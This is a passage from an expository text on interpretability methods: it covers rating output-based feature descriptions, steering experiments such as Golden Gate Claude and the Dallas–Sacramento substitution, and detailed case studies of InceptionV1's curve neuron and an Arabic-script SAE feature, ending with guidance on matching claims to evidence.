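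For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on top examples scored 49.2 per cent on output, those based on token scores computed from the direction scored 56.5, and the combined descriptions scored 66.9. Output-based descriptions do not always score higher, however. On similar features in Llama-3.1-8B, top examples scored 71.8 per cent and token scores from the direction scored 64.2.

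The two kinds of description often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions of each of 100 SAE features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, one was a more general version of the other, and for another 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 had no clear relation. These proportions probably overstate the agreement among features in general, because the sample excluded features with a failed description.

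Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features never fire on the text researchers have collected, so they have no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the silent features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but only 9.1 per cent of those in its MLP layers.

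More recent work still uses both scores. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to turn a feature's direction into a description, rewarding it when texts written from the description activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, its descriptions had an input score of 77.3 per cent and an output score of 71.0, while Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored 62.7 on both. The output score rose even though the reward depended only on inputs, perhaps because the explainer receives the direction, which also determines the feature's effect. In one layer of the larger Gemma 2 27B, the output scores were 38.3 per cent for the new descriptions and 33.0 for the defaults, about what guessing would give.

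The output score matters in practice to anyone choosing features for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that discarding features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective. (Theirs is a score for the feature, whereas that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues rates a description.)

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed another way of rating descriptions of effects. They look at how much more likely a description seems to a scorer after it has read steered text than after normal text:

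S = average of [ log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

Here z is the description, and p is the probability that the scorer assigns to it after reading the text. If the description is "reputation" and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.001 after a normal passage and 0.008 after a steered one, the difference in log probability is ln 8, or about 2.1. A description that fits both passages equally well scores 0.

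For each feature, the researchers take 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. They steer from that token onwards and let the model generate up to eight more tokens. Steering therefore begins where the feature would have fired anyway, which an open-ended prompt such as "I think" doesn't guarantee. They give the explainer ten of the passages, with the tokens whose probability rose most, and use the other 30 for scoring.

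The paper used two baselines, one that replaced the SAE with random directions and one that shuffled the descriptions among the features. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, real features with their own descriptions scored higher than either baseline, especially under stronger steering. Scores were low in early layers, where a feature's effect must pass through most of the model before reaching the text.

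One feature in that late layer makes the model produce words connected with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6, and guessing would score 0.5. It fires wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. So a researcher who discards every feature with a poor input-based score will lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

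### The Golden Gate Bridge and the capital of Texas

The best-known case of steering comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million features on the model's middle layer. One feature fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. When they clamped it to ten times its highest natural activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours as a public demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*.

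The researchers had based their description only on inputs that activate the feature, and they steered the feature in conversations where it was inactive, so the experiment tested the description in new circumstances. But they set the feature to ten times its natural maximum, so the result doesn't show what it does at ordinary strength. They had also picked features with straightforward interpretations. The case shows that a description of inputs can also predict effects, but not how often it does.

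Templeton and colleagues' experiments on program code are less famous but test more exact predictions. One feature fires on a misspelled variable in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. Clamping this feature to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the corrected program would have produced. General disruption would be unlikely to cause opposite errors when the feature is pushed in opposite directions. Another feature fires on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

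Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went further and replaced one concept with another inside a chain of reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Their explanation was that the model first works out "Texas" and then combines it with "capital". The test had four steps:

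1. They trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers, with 30 million features, and traced which features led to "Austin". They sorted the important ones into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and fixed the labels before intervening.
2. They suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Without the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. Without "say a capital", it gave words that were not capitals.
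3. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the "California" features.
4. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. The model answered "Sacramento".

Neither California nor Sacramento appears in the Dallas prompt, and a feature that merely promoted Californian words might as easily have produced "San Francisco". Sacramento is the answer we would expect if the model combines a state with the request for a capital. When the researchers inserted a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because those features fit less well into this reasoning.

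The experiment manipulated groups of features, so it doesn't verify the label of any single one. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Their way of intervening guarantees some agreement with the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mostly on the model's final answer.

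Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Texas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, and rate it above newer methods that include steering by edited text descriptions. They caution that the features belong to the substitute, while "Sacramento" comes from the original model. If the substitute misrepresented the original, its predictions would tend to fail, but a successful prediction doesn't prove that the original contains the same features.

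### The sentiment neuron

A unit may be able to produce an effect without being necessary for it. The sentiment neuron mentioned earlier is an example. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever reported it in their 2017 paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The sentiment neuron alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for all the units together. The network wrote praise when the researchers fixed this neuron at 1 and complaints when they fixed it at −1.

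In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest re-examined the sentiment neuron and found that a sentiment classifier did about as well without it, and in some cases better. A classifier that used 100 random units from the same network did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the network, even though one unit summarized it well.

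This is compatible with the steering result. Radford and colleagues showed that fixing the unit's value is enough to change the tone of a review, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that a classifier can recover sentiment from the other units. Neither experiment tests whether the network needs the unit to keep its own reviews consistent. A test of that would start a favourable review, hold the unit at its average value and check whether the rest stays favourable.

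Combining steering with ablation gives four possible results:

| | Removing the unit weakens the effect | Removing the unit changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Forcing the unit on produces the effect** | The unit probably contributes to the effect in normal runs | Other units can do the same work, or this one doesn't normally do it |
| **Forcing the unit on does nothing** | The unit may work only together with others | There is no sign that the unit has a role in the effect |

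The redundant "an" neurons described earlier belong in the top right cell. A unit in the bottom left cell might signal "name a capital", but that signal can't select a city until another unit supplies the state. Someone who tested the first unit only by steering would wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

Even an intervention that changes the answer exactly as predicted may work in a way that the network itself doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this problem with interchange interventions on directions, which replace only the part of a layer's activations that lies along one direction. If h is the list of activations on the base input, h_s the list on the source input and v a direction of length 1, the new list is

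h′ = h + (v·h_s − v·h)v

Their illustration is a network with three units that copies a number x. The units have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit has no connection to the output, the second has one but is always 0, and the third copies the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit's activation gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This intervention succeeds without changing the third unit, because the difference in the first unit's activation makes the second unit active. If the researcher instead swaps the first two units completely, the activations are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

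Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The researchers used an automatic search to find a direction in one neuron layer that made the model behave as if the two names were swapped. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Normally the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, a logit difference of 3.5. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference and the share of answers that switched to the wrong name.

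| Swapped activations | Fall in the difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |

The direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it, and most of the effect depended on a part that can't reach the output by itself. The layer's 3,072 neurons add only 768 numbers to the running total, so at least three quarters of its possible directions have no effect by themselves. By contrast, a second direction, in the running total after the same layer, reduced the difference by 140.7 per cent and switched 74.8 per cent of the answers. Makelov and colleagues supported it with further tests of the model's mechanism, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

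Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed the search method, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as facts about how activations vary in a network, and see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid the disconnected directions. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, so in their view a search has found nothing if its direction switches 4.2 per cent of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that counting switched answers is too strict a measure, because several parts of the model share the task and three effects of this size together would change the answer.

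Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the third unit of the small network also fails the check for the illusion, even though everyone accepts that this unit does the copying. Only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of its direction can affect the output. Swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect seems to disappear.

This depends on leaving the connected part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the swap for directions of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but under the swap formula it reduces it. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, though, because in a network with a single output the connected part of every direction points the same way. The small network is therefore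 a poor guide to whether the check works in GPT-2. The comparison with the whole layer still works, since it doesn't depend on how the direction is split.

A single neuron can be an inactive unit, like the second unit of the small network, though it can't combine an inactive unit with a disconnected one. Setting that second unit to 2 when the input is 1 gives an output of 5, although the unit is at 0 on every input and plays no part in the copying. Clamping a neuron far above its natural range, or in a context where it never fires, can likewise change the output even if the neuron normally plays no part in the behavior.

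To rule this out, the researcher should find places where the neuron fires without being forced and the effect normally occurs, then lower the activation there. If forcing the full-stop neuron on in the middle of a sentence produces capital letters, the researcher should next hold it at 0 after real full stops. If the model still starts the next sentence with a capital, either other neurons also help produce the capital or the steering worked through a pathway that is normally inactive.

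## Two units examined in full

Researchers rarely apply more than a few of these tests to the same unit. Two of the most thoroughly tested exceptions are a neuron that detects curves in the image network InceptionV1 and an SAE feature that fires on Arabic script in a small language model. Both investigations began with a simple description, and most of the steps could have produced a result that favoured a rival explanation.

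### Four claims about a curve neuron

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Nobody trained it to find curves, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports curve-detecting neurons in every non-trivial image network the team examined carefully. In InceptionV1, the team concentrated on an early layer called 3b, whose curve neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. The OpenAI team expected to understand the ten curve neurons in a week but spent months on them. The most laborious experiments used neuron 379, written 3b:379.

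The team split the description "curve detector" into four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

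A neuron that fired on curves and also on cat fur would be general but not pure. One that fired only on black curves could be pure without being general.

The first evidence came from feature visualisation, which constructs an image that excites the neuron strongly. The images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for making them differ from one another. This was evidence against the neuron being polysemantic, or responding to several unrelated things. Visualising InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so if the curve neuron responded equally strongly to something else, that would probably have appeared too. A weaker response might not appear in such images at all, so the team next examined ordinary photographs.

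### What the photographs showed

The average value of 3b:379 before the ReLU is about −200 across the dataset, and the neuron fires in 11 per cent of cases. The researchers sampled images at random from the whole range, including the negative values that the ReLU sets to zero. The highest values came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, and the low positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

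Many of the strongest images were photographs of clocks, so "clock detector" was a serious rival. An activation is a single number and doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. The team therefore split the neuron's weighted sum into its separate products, each of which is what one earlier neuron contributes at one position. These contributions traced the curves in the images, which supports "curve" over "clock". (The split is approximate, because a small intermediate step with its own ReLU lies between the two layers.)

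Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the neuron's activations. The images came in equal numbers from each band of 100 activation units. The four groups separated clearly by activation. If the neuron had responded to some other property that only clocks and wheels share, other kinds of curves would have been scattered across the activation range.

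But many images that activated the neuron fell outside the two curve groups. Pictures of the contributions showed faint curves in some of these images, and the team suggested that the neuron finds curves better than people do. Cammarata had also looked at hundreds of curves, had begun to see afterimages, and couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was real. Both explanations are plausible, but the pictures are weaker evidence than the blind labelling. The contributions come largely from earlier neurons that detect lines and curves, so almost anything that activates 3b:379 will look somewhat curved when drawn this way. A second labeller could have provided better evidence by judging the disputed images mixed with similar ones that did not activate the neuron.

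The team published no precision-recall curve. The neuron fires strongly so rarely that, when images are weighted by how often each activation level occurs, most of those labelled as curves are ones where it fires weakly or not at all. Labelling errors alone could produce this result. Suppose 1,000 of a million images contain a clear curve in the right orientation and the neuron fires strongly on every one. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1 per cent of the other 999,000, that adds 9,990 false curves, and the measured recall is 1,000/10,990, or 9 per cent, when the true figure is 100 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust a measured recall, but it also means we can't use the photographs to rule out that the neuron misses many curves.

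Instead, the researchers measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation:

share of label c = Σ a·p(a)·p(c | a) / Σ a·p(a)

p(a) is how often activation a occurs, and p(c | a) is the proportion of images at that activation with label c. One firing at 10 therefore counts as much as ten firings at 1. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. The team calls this a conservative measure and attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That may be right, but 45 per cent is a large remainder for the purity claim, and only the strong firings clearly belong to curves.

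### Drawn curves and the angle test

Clear curves are rare in photographs and come without a record of their radius or orientation, so the researchers drew their own on plain backgrounds, with no clock face, wheel or fur around them. Some of these drawings excited the curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset, which is strong evidence for causality. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which is consistent with generality.

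Another explanation, harder to rule out, was that the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. It responds to curves with a wide range of radii, and even somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so perhaps the bend was irrelevant. To test this, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner. If only orientation mattered, a well-placed angle should excite the neuron as much as a curve.

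The neuron responded when either side of the angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and more when both did. The researchers then rounded the corner in stages, and the highest activation rose at every stage. Orientation therefore accounts for some of the response, and curvature adds to it. The result refutes the claim that the neuron fires only on curves, and supports the claim that it fires more the closer a shape comes to a curve in its preferred orientation. The team acknowledges that nobody can draw every possible shape, and angles are only one kind of shape that resembles a curve.

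The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The team calls the detectors fragile and expects that a search over all possible pixel changes would find worse cases. The detectors therefore respond to curves in general, but not always similarly to two nearly identical curves.

The word "curve" also leaves out part of the neurons' behaviour. They respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the marks around a clock face. The researchers call this combing and have seen it in networks trained on other photographs. They list several possible causes, including the spokes of wheels, a use in detecting fur, and a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors, but favour none of them.

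### Whether the ten neurons form a family

The team rotated photographs and found that as one neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron with the next orientation rose. This supports the idea that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. If they were separate detectors for wheels, eyebrows and so on, rotating a picture that excites one of them should not reliably excite another.

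Their coverage is incomplete. A plot of their responses to drawn curves has two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team partly explains these gaps by pointing to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the test on SAE features. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations for which no neuron existed.

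*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that neurons and SAE features both split one continuous range of curve orientations into pieces. When its method could assign several dimensions to a single feature, one such feature stayed active for curves in every orientation and encoded the orientation in its dimensions. This is compatible with the claim that 3b:379 fires on curves, but it weakens the idea that the network has ten natural units for curves and that 3b:379 is one of them.

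The same first description can also be wrong for a neuron one layer later. Neuron 406 in layer 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Someone who tested it only with drawn curves might have kept the wrong label.

### Reading the weights, then writing them

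All the evidence so far concerns when the neuron fires. Testing the most demanding claim, about how the weights produce the firing, requires examining the weights themselves. Olah and colleagues explain that 3b's curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The connection between two neurons is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position. When a simpler curve detector has the same orientation as the 3b detector, the positive weights in this grid form an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. When its orientation is opposed, the weights along the arc are negative. The neuron thus adds up evidence that each point on the arc contains a short piece of curve running in the right direction. For a 3b detector with another orientation, the whole pattern is rotated.

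A simplified, made-up example shows how this produces the results for edges and angles. Suppose a neuron detects arches by checking three points, where the line should rise, run level and fall. Each matching piece adds 1, each opposing piece subtracts 1, and the constant is −0.5.

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Angle shaped like a roof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
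| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bowl | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The same sum that detects the arch also produces the weak responses to the angle and the line, so they don't indicate a second function. This supports the purity claim where the labelled photographs left it in doubt.

Reading weights can also mislead, because a researcher can pick out the few that fit an explanation and ignore the rest. Olah and colleagues concede that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. The rival explanation is that these smaller weights account for much of the neuron's behavior and the arcs are just a pleasing pattern.

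Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this by building curve detectors from scratch. They set the weights by hand according to their explanation, without copying the originals. Edge filters feed detectors for short line segments, which feed detectors for longer lines and early curves, which in turn feed the final curve detectors. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, mentions a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, and offers the result as one answer to how researchers know they aren't fooling themselves. Cammarata and colleagues then showed the hand-made and original neurons the same drawn curves. The hand-made neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but handled varied colours and textures less well.

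Rebuilding a neuron is a stronger test than describing it because the weights have to produce a number for every image, and any gap in them leads to a wrong activation. Readers fill the gaps in a verbal explanation without noticing. In the miniature, a neuron built only from the words "adds up pieces that run along the arch" would lack the negative weights and fire on the bowl with an activation of 0.5, even though the description sounds complete. If the small unexplained weights had been essential for detecting curves, the hand-made network should have failed to detect curves. Its trouble with colours and textures shows where the explanation was incomplete.

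The hand-made network's success doesn't prove that InceptionV1 works the same way, since a quite different curve detector could give similar results on the same drawings. Such a coincidence is less likely because the hand-made network follows InceptionV1's steps layer by layer. A stricter test would replace the real neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones and measure the model's accuracy on photographs.

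Researchers have examined few other neurons this fully, because a weight has no clear meaning until they understand the neurons at both ends. They therefore have to work up through every earlier layer first. Curve detectors lie only a few layers from the pixels, their inputs are easy to draw, and the rotated copies cut the number of connections to explain by a factor of about 50. Even so, the hand-made circuit has about 50,000 parameters. A neuron for text about law would lie deeper and have no rotated copies. In 2020 Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as quite well understood, and said that nobody understood any non-trivial network completely.

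### Images that can mislead

Some of the evidence about curves consists of constructed images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can have nothing to do with a unit's behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its feature visualisation. D is an existing doughnut unit, F is an existing feather unit, and E is a classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for constructed images. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

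B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is pushed to zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is pushed to zero and A equals D. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer a false image this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same image without changing that network's accuracy.

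Nobody tampered with the network in the curve study, so a second experiment is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues took units in the last layer of the normal InceptionV1, which each stand for a known class, and compared how the network processes photographs of a class and the image constructed for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the overlap between the neurons activated by the constructed image and by the photographs was about as small as the overlap between photographs of unrelated classes. It rose only in the last third. This is a serious problem for constructed images of whole classes, but it is less direct evidence about 3b:379, whose image was constructed for a neuron in an early layer, with much less of the network between it and the input.

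The paper also proves a limit on what can be predicted from a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Without strong further assumptions about the unit, no method of predicting its activation on other images is guaranteed to beat always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular image is misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, and combining it with examples from the dataset.

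By that standard, two parts of the curve study are weaker. These are the argument for causality from constructed images and the argument that the "unrelated" photographs fit the explanation after all, which used feature visualisation to draw the contributions. The blind labels, the rotated photographs, the drawn curves and angles, the numerical weights and the comparison with the hand-made network don't depend on feature visualisation. Drawn curves are artificial too, and a rigged network could treat them differently from photographs, but then the results from the labelled photographs would have disagreed with those from the drawings.

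### A computable definition of Arabic text

The curve study relied on one person's judgment of what counts as a curve. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues avoided this by choosing features whose descriptions a program can check. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. One feature, A/1/3450, fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so its description is "Arabic script" rather than "the Arabic language".

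Their stand-in for the description is a score for any string s:

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ] = log [ P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) ]

The second form follows from Bayes' rule and is easy to compute because Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks. The program sets P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in s comes from those blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. About 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are Arabic script, so P(Arabic script) is about 0.0013, and the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second. For tokens that are only part of a character, the program uses the share of their occurrences that belong to Arabic script. Each token receives the highest score of any string that ends with it.

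Anyone can rerun this on millions of tokens and get the same labels, but it makes some crude mistakes, such as counting a full stop in the middle of an Arabic paragraph as not Arabic.

Bricken and colleagues first measured specificity, which corresponds to precision. Arabic script made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired, over 600 times its share of the text. A polysemantic feature that also fired on English dialogue would have scored far lower. Arabic script's share rose from 25 per cent among the weakest activations to 98 per cent among those above 5. As with the curve neuron, most of the total activation came from inputs that fit the description, but many weak activations came from inputs that did not.

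The feature's sensitivity, or recall, was weaker. In a random sample, it missed five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic word for "the". When a letter was split into two tokens, the feature usually fired only on the second. Other features fired in both kinds of cases this one missed, much as the "short" feature fires in place of the "starts with S" feature. The rival explanation, "all Arabic script", is therefore wrong if it means that the feature fires on every token of Arabic script.

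The paper gives no separate figure for recall but reports a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the yes-or-no version of the score over 40 million tokens. If the activation were also yes-or-no, the correlation for something this rare would be close to

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

and a precision of 0.81 would imply a recall of 0.74²/0.81, or about 0.68. The real activation varies in strength, so this is only a rough guide.

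A low correlation can also come from a flaw in the stand-in. Bricken and colleagues tested three other features the same way, including one for base64, which writes computer data as letters and digits.

| Feature | Correlation with its stand-in | Correlation with the closest feature in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
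| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The base64 stand-in also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which activate a different feature. The DNA stand-in rejects sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", although the feature correctly fires on them. Someone therefore still has to read the cases where a stand-in and its feature disagree before concluding that the feature is wrong.

### What the Arabic feature does to the output

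An SAE learns from activations alone, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. In the first of three tests of this possibility, Bricken and colleagues computed token scores from the feature's direction. Most scores were near zero, but a small, separate group of tokens, mainly Arabic characters and pieces of them, had high scores.

This calculation could overstate the effect if, for example, the feature fires only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. So the researchers also set the feature to zero throughout real passages. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, both where the feature had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active, while its prediction of a full stop improved. The researchers present these effects as examples, without matched control features.

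Finally, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting, and held the feature at its highest observed activation. This kept the feature within its natural range, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was set to ten times its maximum. The text that followed matched the description. The result could instead have supported "text that isn't in English", since a feature with that role might have led the model to write Russian or Korean.

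The SAE might also have simply rediscovered a neuron. The researchers found only one neuron with Arabic script in its 20 top-activating examples, and only one of those examples contained Arabic. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's, number 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for a small part of its activity. Labeling the layer's neurons individually would therefore not have revealed the feature.

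The last column of the table is a check on whether the feature is an accident of one training run. The second model had the same design and training data but started from different random weights, and its closest feature behaved almost identically. A model trained on different text might still lack such a feature.

Bricken and colleagues say they chose these features because they are easy to analyse. In later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the stand-ins don't extend to more abstract features, because no list of characters defines a concept such as neuroscience. They instead asked a language model to rate how well each activating text fitted the description, from 0 to 3, so the result again depends on a scorer that may judge badly.

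### The tests each case lacks

| | Curve neuron 3b:379 | Arabic-script feature |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what labelled the inputs | One researcher, over 800 images | A program, 40 million tokens |
| Precision | Good for strong firings; 55% of average activation from curves and imperfect curves | 81% of active tokens; 98% above an activation of 5 |
| Recall | No figure | No separate figure; correlation 0.74 |
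| Near misses made for the purpose | Angles, lines, rounded corners | None |
| Effect on later layers or output | Read from the weights | Calculated, ablated and forced |
| How earlier weights produce the firing | Read and rebuilt by hand | Not part of the case |
| Same unit in another network | Similar neurons, judged by eye | Correlation 0.91 |

The evidence for the curve detector is weakest on how the neuron affects the rest of the network. One of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues give for curve detectors is that later detectors for circles and spirals use these neurons as expected, but none of the seven measures what InceptionV1 gets wrong without them. Olah did run such a test on another part of the network. After he removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A researcher could test 3b:379 by predicting which part of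 a circle the later circle detectors will stop responding to, then removing the neuron.

The evidence for the Arabic feature mainly lacks near misses. Arabic words written in Latin letters would separate the script from the language more sharply than Farsi and Urdu do. The evidence also leaves open whether the feature signals that Arabic script has just appeared or that more is about to follow. The second is possible because the DNA feature fires on the characters "'-" in "5'-TCT", which aren't DNA but come directly before it. In running Arabic text the two descriptions nearly always agree, so 40 million tokens do little to distinguish them. A bilingual dictionary would distinguish them better, because English follows each Arabic headword and the feature should be inactive on the last Arabic token only if it signals what comes next.

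## Deciding which claim the evidence supports

The curve neuron and the Arabic-script feature passed different tests, so researchers can make different claims about them. The strength of each claim depends on its verb, so researchers should choose a verb that the tests support.

### Five wordings

| What a researcher may write | Least evidence needed | Result that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
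| "Fires on X" | The neuron fires on most new inputs that fit X, chosen without looking at its activations, and far less often on ordinary inputs | It stays silent on many inputs that fit X, or fires as often on ordinary ones |
| "Fires only on X" | Nearly all of a random sample of its firings, weak ones included, fit X, and near misses leave it silent | A sizeable group of firings that don't fit X |
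| "Fires because of X" | In pairs of inputs that are otherwise alike, removing X stops the firing, while changing other things doesn't | The neuron still fires without X, or stops when something else changes |
| "Contributes to Y" | Where the neuron fires unforced, lowering its activation changes the output Y as predicted, and lowering matched controls doesn't | Y changes no more than with the controls, even after the researcher has also removed possible backups |
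| "Computes X by Z" | A neuron built only from the stated inputs and weights gives about the same activations on new inputs | The rebuilt neuron gives different activations, or inputs missing from the account turn out to matter |

The researcher has to replace "most" and "nearly all" with numbers before running the test. The evidence can support one wording without supporting those above it. If a neuron fires on some breeds of dog and on nothing else, "fires only on dogs" is true, but "fires on dogs" is misleading because it suggests that the neuron fires on all breeds. Steering alone justifies saying that a neuron "produces Y when set to 8", but not that it "contributes to" Y.

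Some common words imply several of these claims at once. "Detects court rulings" suggests that the neuron fires on rulings, on little else, and because of them. A writer who has tested only one of these claims should spell out that claim instead of using "detects".

### A test record and the sentence it permits

Suppose a researcher tests the neuron whose top six examples were all about court rulings. Before the test, the researcher specifies the claim that, in English news, the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on nouns for a court's decision, such as "ruling" and "verdict". The researcher will write "fires on" if the activation exceeds 2 on at least 80 per cent of such nouns, and "fires only on" if at least 95 per cent of the activations above 2 are on such nouns. The results are invented.

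| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 random held-out news sentences with such a noun | Fires on the noun in 264 (88%) |
| 300 random news sentences without one | Fires in 3 (1%) |
| 300 random firings from the same news collection | 213 on such a noun (71%), 48 on a referee's decision in sport (16%), 39 with no clear pattern (13%) |
| 60 pairs that replace the noun with an unrelated one | Stops firing in 54 |
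| 60 pairs that keep the noun and change the words before it | Keeps firing in 52 |
| Ablation at 500 firings, expected to make legal terms less likely as the next word | Their probability falls from 0.210 to 0.206, and to 0.205 with matched controls |
| Weights | Not examined |

This record supports the claim: "In English news, the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on about 88 per cent of nouns for a court's decision, usually because of the noun itself. However, 29 per cent of its firings are on other things, and more than half of those are referees' decisions."

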